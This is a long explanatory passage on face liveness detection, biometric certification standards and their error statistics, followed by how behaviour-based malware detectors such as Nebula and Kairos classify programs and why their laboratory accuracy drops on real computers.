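Haider suggests staff follow up on warnings, for example by requesting a new recording on another device or calling a phone number obtained from a separate source. He advises against asking them to spot deepfakes by eye, which he considers unfair and unreliable. Lower limits on new accounts would also reduce what a fraudster gains from a fake that gets through.

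### Testing for injection

CEN, the European standards body, published CEN/TS 18099 in late 2024. It sets out how a laboratory should test whether a biometric system detects injected data. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers fakes shown to a real camera, so a product can pass either test and remain weak against the other kind of attack. ISO has since started its own project on injection detection, ISO/IEC 25456.

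The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, also addresses injection in its requirements for face verification. However, according to Haider, the published requirements do not call for an independent laboratory to attempt such attacks. A certificate may therefore depend partly on the manufacturer's documents.

Virtual cameras, emulators, altered phones, altered apps and images sent directly to the server each attack a different point in the path, so passing a laboratory test against one gives little information about the others. Results for an iPhone app may not apply to the same provider's website. Haider recommends that buyers ask which attacks and platforms the laboratory tested, when it tested them, and how often the system rejects genuine users.

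## Liveness detection and the tests a face unlock must pass

Liveness detection has to catch fakes held in front of the camera, because securing the path images take after the camera does not stop them. Liveness networks make few mistakes on fakes like those in their training data, but often many more on other kinds. Certification schemes limit the mistakes a product may make, but they vary in strictness, and each covers only the fakes that the laboratory tries.

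### Training on real and fake faces

To train a liveness network, engineers collect pictures of real faces and fakes and label each one. The network estimates *p*, the probability that a face is live, and training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. A common choice is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 for a real face and 0 for a fake. If the network gives a mask a *p* of 0.9, the loss is 2.3. Once training has lowered *p* to 0.1, the loss is only 0.1. Unlike a matching network, a liveness network gets no reward for learning whose face it sees.

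Klinowski and Kordos (2026), in *Multi-Stream CNN with Attention for Single-Image Face Spoofing Detection*, trained a network on CelebA-Spoof, a collection of 183,964 pictures of real faces and 362,738 of fakes. The network needs only one colour picture from an ordinary camera. Four parts of it analyse fine texture, colour, the wider context, and the picture's frequencies, which can reveal regular patterns left by a screen or printer. In early versions, the texture part alone classified 98.82% of pictures correctly, but the frequency part alone classified only 71.91% correctly. The finished network, which combines all four, classified 99.28% correctly, accepting 1.85% of the fakes and rejecting 0.15% of the real faces.

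Engineers can also use cues that a single colour picture doesn't contain. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, trace the field from hand-designed texture measures to pulse detection and deep learning. Each cue exposes some fakes but has limits:

| Cue | How it exposes a fake | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and colour | Prints and screens leave fine patterns and change colours | A realistic mask may show neither |
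| Reflection | Paper and glass reflect light differently from skin | The result depends on the lighting |
| Motion | A photograph doesn't blink or move | A video does, and a mask moves with its wearer |
| Pulse | Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of living skin | The change is faint and takes several seconds of video to measure |
| Depth | Photographs and screens are flat | A mask has the shape of a face |

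Heat is not a reliable cue either, because a mask warms up on its wearer's face, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Why new fakes and cameras cause errors

Klinowski and Kordos trained and tested their network on different parts of the same collection, and left tests on other collections to future work. A high score on familiar data can be misleading because training rewards the network for using any difference between the real and fake pictures, even one unrelated to whether the face is live. If every fake had been photographed on the same two screens, the network could get nearly every picture right by recognising those screens' pixels, then accept a fake shown on a newer screen with finer pixels. It could also mistake the visual noise of an unfamiliar camera for a sign of a fake and refuse the owner.

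*Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) lists unfamiliar cameras, lighting, backgrounds and kinds of attack as the main difficulties. More varied training pictures can help with the first three. New kinds of attack are harder to prepare for because there are no pictures of them to train on yet. Some researchers therefore train a network to recognise only real faces and treat anything too different as a fake, but this network may also reject unusual real faces.

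To measure how well detectors cope with unfamiliar data, researchers train them on three collections and test them on a fourth, repeating this until each collection has been the test set. The four usual collections date from 2012 to 2017. Researchers report the *half total error rate*, the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces refused. *DBCF* (2026), which combines two pretrained image networks, has one of the lowest average error rates. *DIME* (2026) trains a network on large numbers of faces before training it to detect fakes. *DINOFAS* (2026) includes a harder test that trains the detector only on artificially generated data. *MMDG-Bench* (2026) uses three different collections, which include depth and infrared images as well as colour.

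| Work | Training data | Average error on unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| *DBCF* | Three of the four usual collections | 3.71% |
| *DIME*, best network | Three of the four usual collections | 5.43% |
| *DIME*, several general-purpose networks | Three of the four usual collections | 15.15% to 16.97% |
| *MMDG-Bench*, best method | Two collections with colour, depth and infrared | 14.40% |
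| *DINOFAS*, artificial data only | One artificial collection | 21.41% |

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on one collection. Using only one of its two networks, the *DBCF* detector had an error rate of 2.67% on one unfamiliar collection and 17.14% on another. A manufacturer can't know in advance which collection its customers' rooms and cameras will resemble.

The four usual collections also contain photographs and screen replays but no realistic masks, so even an error of 3.71% is little evidence of how well a detector catches masks. The error is also an average, which hides the kind of mistake a detector makes. A detector with an error of 5% could accept no fakes and refuse one real face in ten, or accept one fake in ten and refuse no real faces. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) uses a more demanding test, training on one collection and testing on eleven others,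 several of which include 3D masks.

*MMDG-Bench* shows that adding depth and infrared sensors does not by itself solve the problem. Its baseline methods all used these sensors and still had average errors of 20.42% and 21.92%.

### Five detectors and a new kind of mask

Manasa and colleagues tested existing detectors on a type of fake that was absent from their training data, a stretchy nylon mask printed with a photograph of someone's face. They ordered 28 masks from an Etsy seller and used an iPhone 11 Pro as an ordinary camera to collect 3,760 pictures of 100 real people and 51,218 of the masks. (The abstract gives 51,281, but the four parts of the collection add up to the lower figure.) Twenty-five people and three mannequins wore the masks, either over their faces or on the backs of their heads.

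The researchers ran five published detectors without retraining them, using four versions of each that had been trained on different combinations of older collections. The table gives the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of real faces it rejects. The number after ± is the standard deviation across the four versions.

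| Detector | Mask on a person's face | Mask on the back of a person's head | Mask on a mannequin's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% ± 0.9 | 6.3% ± 3.0 | 6.7% ± 1.5 |
| DGUA | 3.4% ± 2.8 | 4.4% ± 0.8 | 4.2% ± 2.4 |
| FLIP | 9.1% ± 2.3 | 5.9% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 6.4 |
| LMFD | 12.6% ± 0.9 | 9.2% ± 1.3 | 12.5% ± 1.9 |
| GACD | 17.4% ± 20.8 | 28.4% ± 32.1 | 20.0% ± 24.9 |

Two of the detectors performed well against a mask that was not in their training data. GACD's results varied so much that some versions must have worked far better than others, although they differed only in their training data. A manufacturer that chose a detector by its published method alone could get a very good one or a nearly useless one.

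A stricter limit on fakes can also make the system refuse many more real faces. When the researchers set CF to accept 10% of the masks on mannequins' faces, it refused 4.82% of real faces on average. When they lowered the limit to 5%, it refused 29.49%, again with large differences between versions.

The real people in the collection were all Asian, and 26 of the 28 masks showed men, so the error rates may not hold for other groups. The researchers filmed the masks on the backs of heads with the phone's rear camera but the real faces with its front camera, so the detectors may have responded partly to the change of camera. The researchers did not test whether the masks would pass face matching.

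### Radar and sound

Besides looking at a face, a phone could send out a signal and measure how the face reflects it. Living skin reflects radio waves and sound differently from silicone, latex or resin, even when a mask looks perfect. Chen and colleagues built a detector called UiAs that uses a small radar, plus a speaker and microphone that work at very high pitches (17 to 22 kHz).

The main difficulty is that the shape of a face affects the echoes much more than its material does. In a pilot test with three people, simpler detectors worked well on the people they had trained on but did little better than guessing on others:

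| Pilot version | Accuracy on familiar people | Accuracy on unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 93.25% | 56.55% |
| Radar only | 96.41% | 62.23% |
| Both, simply combined | 97.92% | 58.40% |

UiAs removes most of the effect of the face's shape by subtraction. Its radio and sound sensors sit side by side, so the shape affects both signals in a similar way, while the material affects them differently. One network converts each signal into a list of numbers and makes the lists comparable. Subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves mainly information about the material. UiAs compares the result with a reference for living skin and accepts the face if the two are similar enough. The reference comes from recordings of participants' palms, which have no eyebrows or hair to disturb the signal.

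In the main test, the researchers trained the detector on 12 of the 14 people at a time and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 93.25%, which fell to 53.25% without the subtraction. In the same test, a camera-only network accepted 99% of the masks, while UiAs accepted 4.80%.

UiAs also refused 8.70% of real faces. If an owner unlocked their phone 50 times a day, the detector would refuse them about four times a day, and only about one day in 100 would pass without a refusal (0.913⁵⁰ ≈ 1%). A second try would often succeed, but not if the cause was the owner's glasses or how they held the phone. The matching network would add its own refusals.

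A thief whose mask works in 4.80% of tries has about a 22% chance of unlocking the phone within five independent tries. This per-try rate is still far lower than for the commercial devices in the same paper, which masks unlocked in 64.17% of attempts. If a phone used both its existing checks and UiAs, and the two made independent mistakes, a mask would pass both in about 3% of tries.

These estimates depend on how well the result carries over to other masks. All the fakes in the main test came from one custom silicone mask, and the training data included another silicone mask. In a separate test, accuracy was at least 92.2% with latex and resin masks that were new to the detector. Chen and colleagues tested distances of only 15 to 25 cm, whereas Face ID works best at 25 to 50 cm. They also left open how the detector would perform with sensors from different manufacturers, and whether an attacker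 could fool it by sending false radio or sound signals.

### How laboratories count errors

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines separate error rates for the liveness check and the whole system. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of fakes that the liveness check classifies as real. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of real faces that it classifies as fake. The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that the whole system, including face matching, accepts.

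For example, if a liveness check passes 20% of masks and the matching network accepts half of those, the APCER is 20% and the IAPAR is 10%. Android's spoof acceptance rate measures the same thing as the IAPAR. Laboratories calculate the rate separately for each *species* of fake, which is a group of fakes made by the same method, such as printed photographs.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not set a pass mark. Google, industry groups and test laboratories choose their own, so a buyer who sees "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" still does not know how many fakes got through.

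### Android's three classes

Google sorts Android biometric systems into three classes by how well they resist fakes and how well they protect the path from sensor to decision. Level A fakes are simple, and Level B fakes take more skill or effort.

| | Class 3 (strongest) | Class 2 | Class 1 (weakest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof acceptance rate, all fakes | Up to 7% | 7% to 20% | 20% to 30% |
| Level A fakes | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
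| Level B fakes | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% |
| Any single species | Up to 40% | Up to 40% | Up to 40% |
| Path from sensor to decision | Secure | Secure | May be insecure |
| Can open the lock screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can confirm identity in apps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can release an app's protected keys | Yes | No | No |
| Longest time before the phone requires the PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

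For the two weaker classes, the phone must also ask for the PIN, pattern or password after four hours of inactivity or three failed attempts. All three classes have the same false acceptance rate for strangers, 1 in 50,000.

A face unlock's class affects which apps it can open. The password manager 1Password accepts only Class 3 face unlock on Android, according to a reply to musbachjohn in *Android 1password face biometrics*.

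A phone in Class 3, the strongest class, can still be easy to fool with one kind of fake. Suppose a laboratory tries ten species of fake equally often, and the phone accepts nine of them 3% of the time each and the tenth, a mask, 40% of the time. The average is 6.7%, so the phone could still meet the overall limit for Class 3. A thief with that mask would have about a 92% chance of getting in within five independent tries. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, that Class 3 phones accept each species no more than 7% of the time.

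Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* (2023) said that the limit for a strong rating should be closer to 1% of fakes accepted. A manufacturer whose system accepts 1% of fakes gets the same label as one whose system accepts 7%, so manufacturers have less reason to spend money on the better system.

### Seven successes in 100 attempts

Android's formula for the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) is

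SAR = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*_E) / (*U* × *E*) × 100%,

where *E* is the number of enrolled faces, *U* is the number of attempts on each, and *Sᵢ* is the number of successful attempts on face *i*. Android requires at least ten different faces and ten attempts on each. If a fake succeeds seven times in such a test, the rate is 7 / (10 × 10) = 7%, exactly at the Class 3 limit.

With only 100 attempts, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 14%. A phone with a true rate of 10% would have about a one in five chance of passing the test, and one with a true rate of 5% would have about a one in eight chance of failing it.

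These figures hold only if every attempt is independent. If all seven successes involved the same person, the laboratory would have found one vulnerable face among ten. The share of vulnerable owners could then be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The laboratory would have to test more people to narrow that range, because more attempts on the same ten faces would not.

More attempts also take time. For a margin of error of five percentage points, Android lists 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of testing with ten people. A margin of one point would take about 800 hours.

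### FIDO's limits

The FIDO Alliance runs a separate certification programme. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets four levels for biometric parts of devices:

| Level | Highest rate for each species of fake | Highest false rejection rate | People in the matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 7% | 25 |
| 1+ | 15% | 5% | 245 |
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 25 |
| 2+ | 7% | 5% | 245 |

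The laboratory tests six Level A and eight Level B species with 15 people, and each of the 14 species must meet the limit. If the laboratory chose a mask that a phone accepted 40% of the time, the phone would fail all four levels, even if it could still qualify for Android's Class 3.

The document's table and text disagree on how often a system may accept strangers. The table allows 1 in 100 at levels 1 and 2, and 1 in 10,000 at levels 1+ and 2+. The text allows 1 in 100 at levels 1 and 1+, and 1 in 10,000 at levels 2 and 2+. The table is probably right, because testing for a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes far more than 25 people.

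Some laboratories also offer tests with stricter limits. iBeta (2022), a test laboratory, describes a second-level liveness test with 750 attempts, in which no more than 1% of fakes may get through. The test uses five kinds of fake, typically including silicone, latex or resin masks, each made from materials costing no more than $300. The $2,000 masks that Chen and colleagues used would be too expensive for this test, so a product could pass it and still unlock for such a mask.

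### What a certificate leaves out

Android's face test covers photographs, videos and 3D-printed masks of the owner. Android acknowledges that the test omits attacks that don't copy the owner's face, such as those using LEDs or patterns made to match many people. It says these attacks have not been shown to work against systems that measure depth, though future research may well change this. The computed 3D patches described earlier fooled devices with depth cameras, which suggests that the test already needs to be broader. Injection attacks need a separate test, such as CEN/TS 18099.

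Results also depend on who makes the fakes and how well. Android specifies which types of fake to test, but someone must choose the printer, screen or mask maker, and a poor fake makes a phone look safer than it is. To rule out the worst fakes, Android accepts only those that would match the owner if the liveness check were off. It also requires independent testing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* (2025). But a manufacturer that pays for a test has little reason to ask for the most difficult fakes.

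FIDO lets the manufacturer set the threshold but requires it to stay the same throughout testing, so the manufacturer can't use a strict setting to reject fakes and a lenient one to accept owners.

Certificates are least informative about differences between groups of people. Android warns that tests across genders, ages and ethnicities often find much worse performance for some groups, and it tells testers to check for this. However, its formula averages over everyone tested and sets no limit for each group. If two of the ten people tested belonged to one group, a fake could succeed in 35% of attempts on those two and none on the others, and the result would still be 7%.

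FIDO offers an optional test of group differences, in which the false rejection rate must stay below 6% for each age, gender and skin-tone group. The test requires at least 245 people and measures only how often a phone rejects real users, not how often it accepts fakes. A phone could therefore pass even if photographs of darker-skinned owners unlocked it more often than photographs of other owners. The survey *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025) identifies demographic bias and controlled laboratory conditions as weaknesses in the data and methods used to test detectors.

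### Why phones that open for a photograph are still on sale

Android's rules allow a Class 1 system to open the lock screen even if simple fakes, including printed photographs, succeed in 30% of attempts. At that rate, a thief would have about a 66% chance of getting in within three independent tries. Until Android 13, manufacturers did not have to measure the spoof acceptance rate of Class 1 systems.

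The 133 phones that Which? unlocked with a photograph therefore did not necessarily break Google's rules, although a phone that a photograph unlocked every time would exceed the limit for any class.

Google limits what a weak system can do, for example by blocking its use in financial apps. Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* (2018) reports that phones with weak biometrics would also have to show a warning. This approach lets manufacturers offer face unlock on cheap phones without paying for extra sensors, but it leaves owners to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

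Some organisations make that decision for their staff. A US defence rule published in STIG Viewer's *Samsung Android must be configured to disable authentication mechanisms providing user access* (2026) requires administrators to turn off face recognition on Samsung phones unless the phone's security evaluation covered it. Android describes Class 1 as temporary and says it could remove the class, but gives no date, so ordinary buyers may eventually get similar protection.

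## How a behaviour-based malware detector decides

Unlike face unlock, which relies on one short scan, a malware detector can examine a program first as a file on the disk and then as a *process*, meaning a program that is running. Products usually examine behaviour last, so the behavioural model classifies only the programs that earlier checks could not classify.

### From the attachment to the alert

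Suppose an office worker receives an email with a malicious program disguised as an invoice. Kaya and colleagues describe the usual order of checks, based on security companies' public documents. A security product first compares the file with *blocklists* of known malicious files and with *signatures*, which are features typical of known malware. These checks are fast and rarely raise false alarms, but malware authors can easily avoid them. For example, a blocklist may identify a file by its *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. The security company Kaspersky notes that adding a single byte to the end of a file defeats this kind of check.

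Next, a static model examines the file without running it. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* (2021) describes a two-stage version. The product first calculates a few features that need little computation and uses them to place the file in a group of similar files. If all the known files in the group are harmless, the scan ends. If they are all malicious, the product flags the file. For most mixed groups, it calculates features that need more computation and applies a model trained for that group. According to Microsoft, Defender can also hold a suspicious file for a few seconds while a neural network in the cloud examines its full contents.

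The fake invoice is new, and its author has encrypted most of its code, so the static model finds nothing conclusive. When the worker opens it, the product lets it run and records what it does. If the behavioural detector flags the program, the product may stop it, quarantine or delete its files, or alert the company's security staff. Some products can also undo the program's changes, for example by restoring documents from saved copies.

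### The last line of defence

The behaviour check comes last mainly because a static check is safer, as it can stop a program before it runs. Running every unknown program in a sandbox first would also be safe, but Kaya and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable. The detector therefore has to classify the program by what it does on the worker's own computer.

Kaya and colleagues call this stage "the last line of defense", and they count any execution of malware as an infection. If the fake invoice encrypts 50 files a second and the detector takes three seconds to decide, the worker will have 150 encrypted files. A rollback might restore them, but it could not take back a password that the program had already sent to its author. The detector would have more evidence if it waited longer, but the malware could do more damage in that time.

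A late verdict can still prevent most of the harm. Microsoft describes an attack on 100 organisations in which emailed documents exploited an old flaw in Office to install Lokibot, malware that steals passwords. Models in the cloud recognised the exploit and sent the computer a command to block it. Where the attack got further, a second layer detected *process hollowing*, in which malware replaces the contents of a legitimate process with its own code. Microsoft says this layer stopped the process and removed the Lokibot files. This is the company's own account of a success, so it doesn't show how often such attacks get through.

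### What the sensor records

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file or use the network, and this request is known as a *system call*. Windows programs usually make these requests through ready-made functions, and researchers refer to calls to those functions as *API calls*. A sensor can record requests at either level. Windows and Linux both have built-in logging systems that supply much of this information.

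Almost every recorded action has innocent uses:

| Type of event | Harmless example | Malicious example |
|---|---|---|
| File | A word processor saves a document | Ransomware overwrites it |
| Process | An installer starts a helper program | A fake invoice starts a program that steals passwords |
| Registry, the Windows database of settings | A chat program sets itself to start at login | Malware does the same |
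| Network | A program checks for updates | A program sends stolen files |
| Mutex, a marker that stops a program from running twice | A music player avoids opening a second copy | Malware avoids infecting a computer twice |

Products vary in what they record. The commercial traces that Kaya and colleagues studied covered files, processes, the registry and mutexes, but not network connections. Defender also scans the memory of running processes and receives information from the software that runs scripts. This helps when an attacker has scrambled a script, because it must become readable before it can run.

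Some attacks leave little or nothing in these logs. In *KAIROS*, Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023) exclude attacks on hardware and attacks that leak information through side effects such as timing, because system logs typically don't capture them. They also assume that the attacker has not taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system, since an attacker who controlled it might falsify the log.

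Other attacks involve no malicious program. An intruder can sign in with a stolen password and use the computer's own tools. *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 industry report that attributed nearly 40% of breaches to malware, which leaves more than half to other causes.

### Reading a trace as text

A detector can treat a trace as a document in which each action is a few words long. Earlier detectors used convolutional networks, which pick up patterns among neighbouring words, or recurrent networks, which read the words in order and keep a running summary. That summary can lose important details when the trace is long. Nebula uses a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern chatbots, to compare words with one another directly.

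Software has to clean the log before the transformer can do this. Nebula keeps API calls with their arguments and results, file operations, network connections, and registry access. It then replaces details that vary between computers, such as user names and exact internet addresses, with general labels so that the transformer doesn't memorise them. In the training data, more than 6,000 different file paths remained after some cleaning, and only about 400 of them appeared more than once.

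Trizna and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, to measure how much cleaning helped. Without cleaning, the model scored about 0.99 on reports from the same period as its training data, but only 0.73 to 0.75 on reports from three months later. With cleaning, it scored about 0.91 on the later reports.

### A short trace, from log to score

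Suppose the fake invoice performs four actions on Anna's computer. The table shows, in simplified form, how Nebula processes them. The final column contains *tokens*, the numbers that stand for words in the model's vocabulary. The log and the numbers are invented.

| Logged action | After cleaning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read C:\Users\Anna\Documents\budget.xlsx | read DRIVE users USER documents budget.xlsx | 12, 4, 31, 5, 88, 1 |
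| Write C:\Users\Anna\Documents\budget.xlsx | write DRIVE users USER documents budget.xlsx | 15, 4, 31, 5, 88, 1 |
| Add itself to the registry's start-up list | set registry startup | 23, 9, 64 |
| Connect to 203.0.113.7 on port 443 | connect PUBLIC-ADDRESS 443 | 40, 7, 52 |

Nebula's vocabulary contains the 50,000 most common words. "Budget.xlsx" is too rare to be included, so it becomes token 1, which stands for any unknown word. The model's input therefore shows that the program overwrote a file in a user's documents folder, but not which one.

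Nebula uses only the first 512 tokens of each trace, so anything later has no effect on the score. This trace has only 18 tokens, so the software adds 494 blank ones. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position, so the order of actions, such as whether a program reads a file before or after writing it, can affect the score.

The main calculation is *self-attention*:

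Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. *Q*, *K* and *V* contain these lists for all the tokens, and *d* is the length of a key. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a relevance score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores for "write" are 2 with "read", 1 with "connect" and 0 with itself, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then mixes the three values in those proportions, so the new list for "write" also carries information about "read" and "connect".

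Comparing all 512 tokens with one another would take 262,144 comparisons. Nebula divides them into eight blocks of 64 and compares tokens only within a block, which takes 32,768. The final part of the network has to combine actions from different blocks.

After two rounds of self-attention, a small classifier produces the score. Suppose it gives the fake invoice 0.93. The product would flag the program at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95. A word processor also reads and writes documents and connects to the internet, so a useful model has to respond to the combination of actions.

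It is less clear that Nebula bases its scores on behaviour in this sense. Trizna and colleagues calculated which tokens influenced its decisions most. For malware, the top token was advapi32, a Windows library that programs can use to seek extra privileges or control services, so its influence makes sense. But eight of the ten most influential tokens for harmless programs were numbers such as 0x406018. Some of these may be memory addresses that happened to be common in the training data and have little to do with what a program does.

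Nebula is a research model, and its released versions are not meant to protect real computers. Its main training data came from an emulator, software that imitates Windows, and the researchers analysed complete reports after each run had ended. A commercial product may have only milliseconds to decide while a program is still running.

### Graphs of processes, files and connections

A trace of a single program can miss an attack that several programs carry out. If the fake invoice saves a second program and Windows starts that program at the next login, the theft will appear in the second program's trace. A *provenance graph* records how the two programs are connected. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is an event linking two of them. Cheng and colleagues use nine kinds of event, such as a process starting another process, writing a file or sending data.

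A *graph neural network* gives each node a list of numbers and updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. After two updates, a node's list also reflects nodes two steps away. The network can therefore score two programs differently when they perform the same action, if one came from an email attachment and the other from a trusted installer.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) says that graph networks are commonly used for this work, but warns that published results are hard to compare. The way researchers collect logs and build graphs can leave accidental clues that make an attack easier to find. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) says that many graph networks treat all nodes and edges alike, which makes harmless and malicious behaviour harder to tell apart and leads to false alarms.

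A graph can also help an analyst understand an alarm. Cheng and colleagues tested their detector, Kairos, on a simulated attack run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The attacker broke in through the Firefox browser, installed several malicious programs, and returned days later to search the network for other computers. About 3,100 of the 32.4 million log entries belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced the graph from 32.4 million edges to 29, which showed most of the attack but left out a few steps.

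### Learning only normal activity

Developers trained Nebula on labelled examples of malware and harmless programs. A developer can instead train an *anomaly detector* on normal activity alone and have it flag whatever differs too much from that activity. This choice is separate from the choice between text and graphs. Kairos, for example, is a graph network that learns only from normal activity.

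During training, Kairos learns to reconstruct each event from the recent history of the nodes involved. A large error means the event was unexpected. A common measure of such an error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to what happened. If a browser opens a connection and the network gave that a 90% probability, the error is 0.1. If the browser runs a new file from the user's home folder and the network gave that a 0.1% probability, the error is 6.9.

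Kairos divides time into windows and links those that share suspicious nodes, so it can connect the stages of an attack that lasts for days. It raises an alarm when the combined score of a linked set passes a threshold, not after a single unusual event.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of an attack to detect it, but it may flag harmless activity just because it is new. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from enterprise computers and found that three wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless items when normal activity changed often. They also found that attackers are sometimes inside a system before anyone installs the detector, which may then learn the attack as normal.

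How normal behaviour is defined matters even for simple detectors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a cloud database detector that learned how much data each account usually read from each table at each hour. The detector found 29 of 39 simulated data thefts without adding any false alarms. A version that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups.

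### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector when malware is rare. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, 44 of the 23,617 processes, files and network connections in a Windows machine's log were malicious. The table compares four detectors at their default thresholds with an imaginary one that flags nothing. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts, averaged over ten runs.

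| Detector | Accuracy | Malicious items found, out of 44 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that flags nothing | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Orthrus | 99.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Flash | 95.1% | 11 | 1,123 |
| Kairos | 88.0% | 42 | 2,821 |
| Magic | 54.9% | 32 | 10,632 |

Kairos found nearly all the malicious items but was less accurate than a detector that never raises an alert. Orthrus was the best of the four at ranking. It would score a randomly chosen malicious item above a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time, but its default threshold was too strict for this machine. The *operating point*, the pair of error rates that a chosen threshold produces, therefore matters more to a user than accuracy.

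Nebula's results show the same thing on a smaller scale. Trizna and colleagues tried three ways of splitting the log into tokens. The most accurate, at 91.0%, caught 52% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Another was 90.5% accurate but caught 57% at that rate, the most of the three, so it would be the best choice for a product limited to that false-positive rate.

Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high for many products, because harmless programs far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a vendor protects 10 million computers, and each runs ten unfamiliar harmless programs a month. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms a month, while 1 in a million would produce 100. QuasarNix, a detector of malicious Linux commands, was built to work at a rate of 1 in a million for a similar reason.

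The product may also act on a false alarm before anyone can review it. Kaspersky gives the example of a product that removes a driver the operating system needs, and warns that even one mistake in a million harmless files can have serious consequences.

Such a low rate is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, a tester would need to check about 3 million harmless programs and get no false alarms. Nebula's main test used 10,000 harmless programs, so a rate of one in 1,000 meant ten false alarms, and the test was too small to measure a rate of one in a million.

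### What Microsoft and Kaspersky disclose

Microsoft describes Defender as a collection of engines, some on the device and some in the cloud. Those most relevant to behaviour are:

| Engine | Where it runs | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitoring | Device | Predetermined rules |
| Behaviour-based machine learning | Cloud, after a trigger on the device | Models that analyse related processes |
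| Script analysis | Device and cloud | Pairs of models, one in each place |
| Sandbox analysis | Cloud | Deep learning classifiers |
| Smart rules | Cloud | Rules written by experts |

When Defender observes a suspicious technique, it sends the cloud the behaviour and the *process tree*, a record of which process started which. Microsoft says models there classify them within milliseconds. In an older post, Microsoft says more than 500 attack techniques could trigger this analysis. Microsoft says it uses deep learning for whole-file and sandbox analysis, but describes the models that classify process trees only as "machine learning". These descriptions give no threshold or error rate for any of these models.

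Kaspersky's 2021 white paper describes the company's behavioural model, a deep neural network. The software links each event in the running program's log to its arguments, such as file names, and extracts patterns that each represent one activity. The network turns each pattern into a list of numbers, then keeps the highest number in each position across all the lists. For example, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1) become (0.5, 0.7). The rest of the network can never turn a higher input into a lower score, so the suspicion score can only stay the same or rise as the program runs.

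Kaspersky says this design prevents malware from lowering its score by mixing in harmless actions. But legitimate programs can't lower their scores either, so a backup program that asks for permission before rewriting thousands of files scores no lower than one that doesn't ask. Kaspersky says it can correct false alarms without retraining the whole model, but it doesn't publish the model's error rates.

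Outsiders can't fill these gaps by testing the finished products. Trizna and colleagues point out that commercial products combine static and behavioural checks, and that vendors keep the behavioural part closed. A high score in a product test therefore doesn't show how much the behavioural model contributed.

### Where hand-written rules take over

In Defender, rules and learned models depend on each other. The list of suspicious techniques determines when the device queries the cloud models, so an attack that triggers nothing on the list may never reach them. The models, in turn, handle actions too common for a simple rule. Microsoft's example is a program that creates a Windows service to keep running after a restart. Malware does this, but so do many legitimate programs, so a rule that blocked every program that does it would be unusable.

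Some rules also come from machine learning. Kaspersky runs related malware samples in an emulator. Its software then finds the samples' shared actions and turns them into a single detection record, which can catch new members of the same family even after their files have changed.

Cheng and colleagues argue that rules have a disadvantage because someone has to update them for new kinds of attack. But an analyst can adjust one rule without changing how the system treats everything else. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* keeps tuned rules in its recommended system for cloud logs and leaves out a learned sequence model, which added 1,425 false positives a day before any filtering. The paper suggests giving the model a separate alert budget or acting on its alarms only when another detector agrees.

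## Why laboratory accuracy falls on real computers

Researchers who develop behaviour-based detectors usually train and test them on traces from a single sandbox. In such tests, detectors catch about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. On an *endpoint*, a computer in actual use, the same kind of detector catches far less, as Kaya and colleagues found when they compared three combinations of training and test data:

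| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | About 17% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | About 49% |

A detector that flagged programs at random would catch 1%.

### A million traces from users' computers

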